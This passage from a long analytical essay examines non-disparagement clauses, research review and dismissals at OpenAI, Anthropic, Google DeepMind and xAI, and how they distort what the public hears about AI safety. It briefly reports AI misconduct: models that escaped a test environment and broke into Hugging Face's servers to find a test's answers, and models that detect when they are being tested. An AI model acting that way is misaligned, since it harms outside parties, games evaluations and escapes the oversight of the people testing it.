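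OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former staff the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed when they left. If that is true, it had never carried out its threat to exclude people from sales either. But the statement covers only "eligible" staff, and the company's exit documents had warned people that they would become ineligible if they didn't sign.

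Former staff also worried about a clause that let the company buy back their units at any time for their "fair market value". Employees had reported a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities each time they received a grant, and some asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their units for nothing. The company replied that it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

Some of this was normal. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over employees' shares, and that OpenAI was far from the only one to take a tough approach. A company can use that discretion to keep its list of shareholders tidy without suppressing criticism. OpenAI's exit papers, however, had explicitly tied the right to sell shares to a contract that banned criticism.

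Less than two weeks after the CNBC story, the company conceded most of these points. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, that people at competitors would be able to join the official tender offers, and that OpenAI would not enforce the forced buyback. Current staff would still have priority if people wanted to sell more than investors would buy. For example, if investors agreed to buy $1 billion of equity and current staff wanted to sell $800 million, former staff who wanted to sell $400 million could sell only half of that.

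OpenAI also left open whether former staff could join its donation rounds, which let current employees give vested equity to charity. The new sales rules were in use by December. Fortune (2024) noted that the tender offer then under way might allow Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned.

In about five weeks, OpenAI gave up its power to cancel former employees' vested equity, most of the bans on criticism and much of its control over equity sales. That was quick for a large company, but the equity rule had been in place for five years, and each concession came after journalists had obtained the documents. Kwon's message suggests that someone had begun to fix the paperwork before the first report appeared, but there is no evidence that the company planned to notify people who had already signed.

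### How outsiders misread the silence

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements. Before May 2024, hundreds of people had left the company with hardly a complaint, which an observer could reasonably have taken as a good sign.

Suppose 50 former employees of a company have serious criticisms of it. If 40% of critics normally speak up, the public hears from 20 of them. Now suppose a secret agreement reduces this to one. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still assume that 40% of critics speak up, and will conclude that there were only two or three. If the agreement were public, the outsider would at least know not to draw any conclusion from the silence.

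For the same reason, the staff's silence doesn't show that they were secretly alarmed. If only five of the 100 had had serious criticisms, the agreement would have produced much the same silence. A person may have left for a better offer, signed whatever OpenAI sent, and had nothing bad to say about the company.

It is unclear how much of the silence the agreements caused. Barnes had signed one but could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She thought having signed probably influenced her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word.

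In Barnes's experience, other pressures were stronger. Confidentiality agreements ruled out criticism based on what a person had seen inside the company. Developers could also cooperate less with a critic's research or make life harder for the critic's colleagues, and many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. This is one person's account, and Barnes ran an organisation that depended on developers' cooperation, so she may have felt the informal pressures more than most. Hilton added that some people might not have noticed the clause when they signed, and that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had tried to enforce it.

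Events after the release support the view that the contracts were only part of the explanation. When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, so the post concluded that the company had probably not written to everyone. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen people she had spoken to before the memo later told her that they had been released, and nobody contacted her, even anonymously, to say otherwise.

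If Piper was right, probably hundreds of people could now have said publicly that they were free to criticise OpenAI, but nearly all of them kept quiet. Some may have worried about the secrecy clause, as the employee who asked for permission did. Hilton also suggested more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to be associated with a controversy. If so few people will make even that statement, outsiders can infer little from their not making a harder one, such as that their old employer's safety work is inadequate.

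The post proposed that everyone who was free to criticise OpenAI should say so, which would make the silence of those who weren't more conspicuous. It borrowed the idea from "warrant canaries", a company's statements that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data, which it can quietly delete if one arrives. The method works only if most of the people who are free to speak take part, and most of them didn't.

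The post's main concern was former OpenAI staff whose later jobs involved evaluating AI developers, some at outside evaluation organisations or the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. Hilton thought the worry was exaggerated. He argued that people in such jobs already have reasons not to criticise companies in public, and that several of the jobs require them to give up their equity anyway. Another commenter replied that even if an agreement had never influenced someone's work, others had no good reason to trust that it hadn't.

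That reply seems right to me about the evidence, whatever one thinks of the individuals. Although a government can ask an evaluator to sell her shares, it can't manage a conflict of interest that she has agreed to keep secret.

The secrecy also harmed people who had not signed an agreement. The post originally listed three prominent evaluation and policy experts as possible signers. Their names were removed after they reported that they had never signed, but until then the public could not distinguish them from people who had.

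## Have Anthropic and Google DeepMind restricted criticism too?

Shortly after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, alleged there that Anthropic had used secret ones too. He said he was confident of this based on private information he couldn't share. By his account, Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or say anything that might harm its business, and never to reveal the promise.

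Habryka knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity, as OpenAI had, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

Other people on the forum could check little of this. One Anthropic employee had reread their contract and found nothing of the kind, but this was weak evidence because OpenAI had presented its ban only when people left. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 gave better evidence, writing that the company had never offered them such an agreement. The practice therefore did not cover everyone who left.

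### What Anthropic admitted

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in early July 2024, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He accepted that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

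He promised people who had already signed that they could say so publicly, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

McCandlish also regretted that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden people from mentioning them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit about this, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and that everyone could now talk about theirs.

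McCandlish may have made an honest mistake, since a co-founder may never read the severance paperwork. But he was also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, and staff were supposed to report breaches of its safety policy to him. If he didn't know that Anthropic had forbidden some former researchers to mention their agreements, outsiders were very unlikely to know.

Nanda's case also shows how one company's secret agreement can distort what people hear from another company's staff. He worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind while secretly bound not to criticise Anthropic. If a journalist had asked him to compare the two companies' safety work, he could have given a sincere answer that left out criticism of Anthropic, and the journalist would have had no way to tell.

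Anthropic later released Nanda from his whole agreement, but its general promise covered only safety concerns, and Nanda noted that the company's position on other people remained unclear. A former employee who thinks the tests for deception are weak can rely on the general promise. If she wants to argue that Anthropic misled legislators about a safety bill, or that its founders have too much power, she has to guess whether the company would count this as a safety concern. Anthropic also said it would keep honouring its obligations under mutual agreements.

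Some commenters complained about the timing of Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic began changing its paperwork about two weeks after the first reports on OpenAI, but told the public only after Habryka's post. For those few weeks, many people compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitors without knowing that one of them had also used secret agreements.

### Severance pay compared with vested equity

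The two companies' terms differed greatly in what a person lost by refusing to sign. Suppose a researcher has $4 million in vested equity and her employer offers her $80,000 in severance pay. Under OpenAI's old terms, refusing would have put the $4 million at risk. Under Anthropic's terms, as McCandlish described them, she would have kept her equity and gone without the $80,000, which she had not yet earned.

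A startup founder in the discussion defended Anthropic on these grounds. Both of the severance templates he had received for his own company, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, banned criticism and required the agreement to be kept confidential. Companies want the ban because a dismissed employee may give a one-sided account of the dismissal, and the company often can't respond without risking a lawsuit. They want confidentiality mainly so that the next person to leave can't demand the same payment.

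If Anthropic's lawyers used a template, the agreements are evidence of carelessness rather than of a plan to suppress criticism. One critic has since alleged that at least one employee asked Anthropic to drop the ban and that it refused. That would weaken the defence, because someone at the company would have considered the clause and decided to keep it. But no named witness supports the allegation.

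Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so most people who resigned from Anthropic may never have seen such an agreement. Commenters asked whether people who resigned had also received the offer, but Anthropic did not answer or give a number in either of its replies. If only people who had lost their jobs received offers, outsiders could infer more from the silence of people who resigned from Anthropic than from that of people who resigned from OpenAI.

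On the other hand, a severance clause applies to the people most likely to have fallen out with their managers. Some of them will have personal grudges, and the public loses little if they keep quiet. But a researcher who lost her job after a long argument about whether a model was safe to release would receive the same offer.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that the contracts some Google DeepMind staff in London signed when they were hired barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. The newspaper had examined one contract and interviewed two current employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that both employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The number of people who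 signed such contracts is not public.

The clause became public because Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, ignored it. She joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She objected first to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud computing to the Israeli state, and then to a deal in April 2026 that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work. She and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned the chief executive against the Pentagon deal, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She stopped working when Google went ahead, formally resigned on 20 October and gave interviews to several news organisations.

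Liguori was not an alignment researcher, and she did not resign because of doubts about alignment. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with the many researchers who had left AI companies for fear that AI would turn against humanity. Besides criticizing the military contracts, she wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions was a terrible idea and would do more harm than good.

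She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different". A dismissed employee can look for other work, but a lawsuit from a company worth trillions of dollars could last several years and use up her savings.

After Liguori spoke out, some of her British colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. They asked Google to delete the clause. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had accepted it as a condition of getting the job. A new recruit has little reason to argue, since she has not yet seen anything at the company that she might want to criticise.

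A Google executive told British staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson also said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. The company added that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

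IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that existing contracts did not change. On 9 November, the headline of Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), an interview with Liguori, still described employees as fighting the clause. Google does not appear to have announced any further change since.

Neither concession helps people who still work at the company. The executive's assurance covers only former staff, and the new contracts lift the ban only once employees leave. A current researcher in London who publicly disputed a claim by Google to have solved alignment would apparently still breach her contract, whether she joined in 2020 or last month.

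### How an unenforced clause keeps people quiet

A clause like this can intimidate people even if Google never uses it and nobody meant it to. One of the employees who spoke to The Washington Post said that if it can't be enforced, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee was guessing at Google's motives, and old contracts often contain clauses that nobody at the company has thought about for years.

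Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that Google would sue her over a critical article, and that defending herself would cost £300,000. Her expected loss from publishing is £6,000, and she probably gains nothing personally. If she is certain that the company is doing something terrible, she may well accept the risk, as Liguori did. But she probably won't publish if she only suspects that a method for detecting deception is less reliable than the company believes.

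The clause therefore discourages people from voicing moderate doubts more than strong convictions, and doubts about alignment are often moderate. A researcher may think that a safety argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, or that a test covers too few situations. Outsiders need to hear such doubts to judge whether alignment is solved, but hardly anyone would risk a lawsuit to express them.

If the executive's assurance persuades the researcher that the chance of a lawsuit is only 0.2%, her expected loss falls to £600. Some people will still hesitate because even a small risk of ruin is too much for them, or because they want to be known for keeping their word, as Beth Barnes did after she signed OpenAI's agreement.

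Even if Google has never enforced the clause against former staff, the clause could still be harmful, because a company has nobody to sue if everyone complies. OpenAI also said it had never carried out its threat.

Some former Google DeepMind staff have criticised the company publicly. While Liguori still worked there, she told Bloomberg under her own name that managers had responded to workers' concerns by asking them to trust the leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* is another insider's account of the Pentagon deal. Its author sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing had come of it by the time Google signed. The author had warned managers that Google would sign, and resigned when it did. The author may never have agreed to the clause, which is known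 only from British contracts, but the essay shows that some detailed criticism reaches the public.

Both critics objected to a Pentagon contract that newspapers had already reported. Outsiders could judge the deal, and hundreds of colleagues had signed a petition against it. A researcher with a private worry about an unpublished safety test would have much less support.

A ban on criticism also distorts the balance of public comment, because it leaves people free to praise. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had solved alignment, 60 of its former researchers might believe the claim and 40 might doubt it. If half of each group would normally comment in public, outsiders would hear from 30 supporters and 20 doubters. If a non-disparagement clause deterred three-quarters of those 20 doubters, outsiders would hear from only five. Support among those who commented would rise from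 60% to 86%, even though everyone who spoke was sincere.

### What a written release would add

An executive's assurance describes what the company intends now, but the clause lasts for life. Liguori is 32, so her clause could outlast several chief executives of Google. Later managers might feel differently about a critic, especially if she were the main witness in a lawsuit or official inquiry.

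If Google did sue, a court might hold it to what the executive had told staff. But the former employee would first have to prove what the executive said and persuade the court that it applied to her, paying a lawyer throughout. With a signed release, she could instead produce one document at the start. She could also show it to a newspaper's lawyers before publication, or to a new employer worried about hiring her.

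A release can also state exactly what it covers. Staff told that Google "does not enforce" the clause may wonder whether this includes someone who has resigned but is still working out her notice, or someone who criticises the company's safety tests the day after she leaves. Even a written release can leave gaps, as some of OpenAI's emails did in 2024. Deleting the clause from every contract, as the staff in London have asked, would leave the fewest gaps.

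Anthropic's 2024 statement carries more weight than an executive's assurance but less than a signed release. It was public and in writing, so anyone can cite it to the company, but it was a comment on an internet forum and covered only safety concerns. Nanda's individual release gave him more freedom to criticize Anthropic than the public statement gave everyone else.

If Google really does not intend to enforce the clause against former employees, it would lose very little by deleting that part. Its reluctance may mean that it sees some value in keeping the threat. It may equally mean that its lawyers are slow or don't want to reopen contracts in which staff might ask for other changes. The dispute was only about a month old in early December 2026, so the delay is weak evidence either way.

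Changing the contracts of new hires does not release anyone who already signed the lifelong clause, including people who resigned years ago. Those who joined before the change also tend to have the most experience with the company's models. For several years, most of the London researchers who could give an informed opinion on a claim that Google DeepMind had solved alignment will probably have signed the old contract.

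### Papers that need the company's approval

A developer can also limit criticism by reviewing research before its staff publish it. The best-known dispute at Google involved Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics there. In 2020, Gebru said Google had fired her after rejecting a paper she had co-written, which questioned an AI technology central to the company's search engine. Google said she had resigned. Fortune (2020) reported that a group of Google's AI researchers then sent management a list of demands, including new policies and the removal of a vice president from their reporting chain.

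Gebru's case is weak evidence about how Google DeepMind treats alignment papers today, because it is six years old and she did not work at DeepMind, which Google then ran separately. It does show how much a company can control by reviewing papers, whatever its contracts say about criticism.

Review lets colleagues catch errors and lets the company delay papers that could help criminals break a model's safeguards. But readers see only the papers that passed. Suppose a team tests a method for detecting deception on ten models, and it works on six. If the company approves a paper on the six successes but holds back one on the four failures because it reveals too much about unreleased models, the published evidence will suggest that the method always works, even if the reviewer had a good reason for each decision.

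A former employee can't easily correct that impression, because her confidentiality agreement would stop her from describing the four failed tests even if she were free to criticise.

### The three developers compared

OpenAI's terms put the most money at risk, and OpenAI has withdrawn most of them. Google's clause involves no known payment or equity, but most of it formally remains in force.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
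|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving, with severance pay; on joining, in some contracts outside the US | On joining, in the contracts of some London staff |
| What the terms banned | Criticising the company or mentioning the agreement | Criticising the company; at least some agreements also banned mentioning them | Criticising Google |
| How long the ban lasted | For life | For life in at least one case, by Habryka's account | For life |
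| What a person risked by refusing | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay, or possibly the job offer where the ban was in an employment contract | Probably the job offer |
| What the company has withdrawn | The threat to vested equity and most of the bans | The terms in its standard agreements, the secrecy, and enforcement over safety concerns | The part of the ban that outlasts the job, for new hires only |
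| Who may still be under a ban | People with mutual agreements | People with mutual agreements; other signers, on subjects besides safety | Everyone who signed the old contract, though Google says it doesn't enforce the ban against former staff |

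## What has happened to researchers who voiced doubt?

A researcher deciding whether to voice a doubt can read her contract and look at what happened to colleagues who spoke up. Some of them lost their jobs, and they usually disagree with their former employer about why.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team meant to keep advanced AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused both of leaking information, though it was unclear what.

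That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document on safety planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for anything sensitive. He had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and had refused to sign the staff letter calling on the board to resign during the leadership crisis of November 2023. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

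In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi wrote that all this didn't look good for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but stressed that it was only one side of the story. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner does not deny that he gave an internal document to outsiders. He and OpenAI disagree about whether that was misconduct or a normal part of research. In 2026 the company had much the same argument with three more employees.

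### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with its internal testing. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days, and they published a report in late August.

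OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and breached its trust. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. In a public statement on 9 October, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

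Two days earlier, an unnamed research leader had told staff the same thing in a memo, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

On 8 October the three employees published their reply, a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were damaging OpenAI's open culture and that talk about the case had made current staff afraid to speak. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to monitor.

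Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, but the only reason anyone gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and nobody put that reason in writing.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and hinted that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

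Wang's explanation was that OpenAI had accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it never did.

OpenAI's statements leave it unclear whether the dismissals were connected to METR. OpenAI did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

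OpenAI has publicly agreed with much of what the three asked for. In the memo, the research leader "strongly" endorsed their recommendations, and OpenAI said it still intended to bring in outside evaluators. According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety can catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety both signed a public statement in July that used the idea. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have dismissed Wang simply for favouring pacing, but it could have objected to how she or her colleagues pursued their aims inside the company.

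As of 9 October, OpenAI had not revealed what information the three had mishandled or who had received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. If Korbak or Balesni gave outsiders details of OpenAI's computer systems that the evaluation did not require, most employers would take that seriously. But if METR needed the information to work out how the models had escaped, sharing it sounds like the job OpenAI had given Korbak.

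Outsiders who commented in the first few days disagreed about how much they could conclude. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI doubted that the law protected this kind of disclosure, but he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom.

Bullock's caution still looks sensible, partly because both accounts could be true. A company may find a real breach of its rules and punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. Suppose ten people at a company still have access to an inbox they no longer need, and it dismisses only the one who keeps asking for more outside audits. She did break a rule, but she probably lost her job because she kept asking for audits. An outsider would need to know how the company had treated the other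 nine to find this out.

All three worked on safety, and two had investigated the same embarrassing incident, which looks suspicious. However, people who deal with outside evaluators have far more chances to share too much than people who write code for the payments system, so OpenAI would probably catch safety staff more often than most other employees even if it enforced its rules fairly.

OpenAI may have decent reasons for giving so few details. It can hardly describe secret information in public without revealing some of it, and accusing named people of specific misconduct could lead to a lawsuit. But these reasons don't explain why, by Korbak's account, it gave him nothing in writing. A private list of the alleged breaches would have exposed no secrets, and Balesni publicly invited the company to send one, though he predicted that it wouldn't.

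The lack of detail also affects people who still work at OpenAI. If the company had announced that Korbak sent METR a particular file without permission, his successor would know not to do that. Instead, she knows only that someone in her position lost his job over how he talked to METR. She may well hold back a document that the rules allow her to share, and METR would probably never find out.

### An engineer's lawsuit against xAI

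In 2024, Devin Kim joined xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok. He worked on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and was soon promoted. On 9 June 2026, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court.

Kim alleges that he lost his job because he kept warning that Grok was unsafe. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". His examples ranged from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He says Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him, dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety.

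xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the early reports contain only Kim's side. According to a law firm's summary of the case, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, Kim also claims that he forfeited equity when he was dismissed. If so, he suffered the loss that any researcher with unvested shares has to consider before she complains.

Kim says that Musk expected proper testing and that Ba ignored those instructions. If this is right, a promise from a company's leaders may not protect a researcher from her own manager, who usually has more influence over whether she keeps her job.

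The timing of the dismissal is suggestive but weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who raises safety concerns every month will always have raised one shortly before losing her job, whatever the reason. A presentation planned for the same week is a more striking coincidence, though the company may say that the decision came first or that Ba had other complaints about Kim's work.

A sceptic could also point to the timing of Kim's suit, though it has no bearing on whether his story is true. He waited nine months and then sued three days before SpaceX planned to sell its shares to the public. The company had a strong reason to settle then, which may explain when he filed.

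The lawsuit should produce better evidence than the argument at OpenAI, which took place mostly on social media. Unless the parties settle or the judge throws the case out, xAI will have to answer the allegations formally, and Kim's lawyers can ask for its internal messages about the dismissal.

Kim stayed in the field after losing his job. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, announced that he would be its president. Not everyone can count on finding a new position like this, and a researcher who only wants to experiment on the most capable models can do so in very few other places.

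### People who resigned

Other critics have chosen to leave. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced their departures within about a week in February 2026. One of them explained the decision in The New York Times. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in a public resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises.

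An outsider can tell from Sharma's letter that an experienced safety researcher was very worried, but it is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's safety methods work. Sharma may have been keeping the company's secrets, or may have cared more about the state of the world than about any particular test.

Tech Brew saw ethical concern as common to the departures but noted that the exact reasons varied. Four resignations in a week is also a small number for three companies that together employ many thousands of people. These four drew attention because the people who left were senior and publicly explained why.

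Jacob Coxon reached far more people when he resigned from Anthropic that September. In posts on X that received more than 115 million views, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and were not saying so as a marketing stunt.

Coxon had worked at the two companies for three years, but only four months of that was at Anthropic, so none of his equity there had vested. If his grant vested evenly over four years, staying another two months would have given him an eighth of it. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

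He still owned equity in OpenAI and could have gained from damaging a competitor, but he accused both companies of the same recklessness. If governments had responded by slowing all the leading developers, his OpenAI equity would probably have lost value too. On balance, keeping quiet was in his financial interest.

His account of Anthropic was milder than the headlines. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

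That admission makes him more believable, since a campaigner who wanted to hurt Anthropic would have left it out. But it also means his warning is mostly a prediction about competition, which an outsider can judge nearly as well as he can. His inside knowledge was about what his colleagues believed and how the models behaved. He said that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, and that he saw this every day.

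The reaction supported his account of what his colleagues believed. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the agency, although Anthropic had said shortly before that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

Coxon's resignation, the most widely read in the industry, had no obvious effect on Anthropic's share price. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his warning and promised a bill to pause AI development, but investors still bought the shares eagerly when the company went public two months later. The price might have been higher without the warning.

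### Staff who speak openly and stay

Many people who still work for AI developers say publicly that the technology could go terribly wrong. On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in became public, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing development in case they are ever needed, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

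Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the statement were not defying their employers, since both companies endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's chief scientist agreed with it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. These figures are weak evidence about the people who didn't sign, because the count used staff totals from LinkedIn, which include people in jobs far removed from safety, and thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on recruiting senior staff.

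The statement was also a compromise. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that it played down the danger. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking into other companies or future ones wiping out humanity. According to thezvi, the vagueness was deliberate and allowed people with very different fears to sign. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree to the text, so an outsider can't tell from a signature alone how likely the signer thinks disaster is.

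Several signers added much blunter statements of their own. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. An alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who signed as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

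The last of these bears directly on whether alignment is solved, and it came from a researcher working at a company whose older London contracts ban criticism of Google. There is no sign that it caused trouble, which is unsurprising because Xerxes was describing a problem that every developer has. Gao and Carroll were likewise writing about a race in which each company can blame the others, or governments for failing to step in.

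Saying that one's own employer is behaving badly takes more courage. The two Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon came close to doing so, since he had accused their company by name of gambling with people's lives. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff also signed an open letter urging limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted how blunt the letter was for this industry, but the signers directed most of that bluntness at government officials, whom they accused of trying to divide the companies.

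Sofia Liguori criticised management at Google DeepMind under her own name for months before she resigned, so open criticism does not always end in dismissal.

Researchers who publicly dispute a specific safety claim by their current employer are much harder to find. A researcher might write, for instance, that her company's test for deception misses half the cases it should catch. She would probably have to reveal confidential results to prove it, and her manager couldn't easily dismiss it as a general worry about the future. She may also have no need to go public. Anthropic's own reports have disclosed faulty training tasks and gaps in its filters, and presumably someone inside the company pointed them out first.

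The blunt statements from July are good evidence that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind can say that advanced AI may be catastrophic, but much weaker evidence that they could say that a safety report their employer published last week is wrong.

### The cases nobody hears about

Most researchers who leave never explain why. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, suspected that many of the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and wasn't ready for it, but he told Fortune that he couldn't speak for all of them.

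Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of such systems, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, some researchers never put their doubts into a draft paper, and people outside the company could not count those cases.

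Without a count of all the researchers who raised objections, the public cases don't show how risky it is to speak up. Suppose 200 researchers at a company raise a serious objection in one year, and the company fires ten of them, three of whom go public. If only 20 had objected and the company had still fired ten, with three going public, newspapers would have reported the same number of firings, but the risk of being fired would have been 50% instead of 5%.

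News coverage may exaggerate the danger of voicing doubt, because a manager who changes a test after a colleague complains rarely makes headlines. Coverage may also understate the danger, since some researchers agree to leave quietly and others keep their jobs but lose influence. Managers perhaps move them to another project or stop inviting them to meetings about release decisions. A researcher in that position would have trouble proving that she had been sidelined.

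Fear can make the record even more misleading over time. Suppose that in the company where 200 people objected, the three public dismissals frighten so many colleagues that only 20 object the next year. If the company again dismisses 5% of objectors, one person loses her job instead of ten. The company could truthfully announce that it had cut such dismissals by 90%, even though fear had kept its managers from hearing 180 objections.

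## Which laws and company policies protect a researcher who voices doubt?

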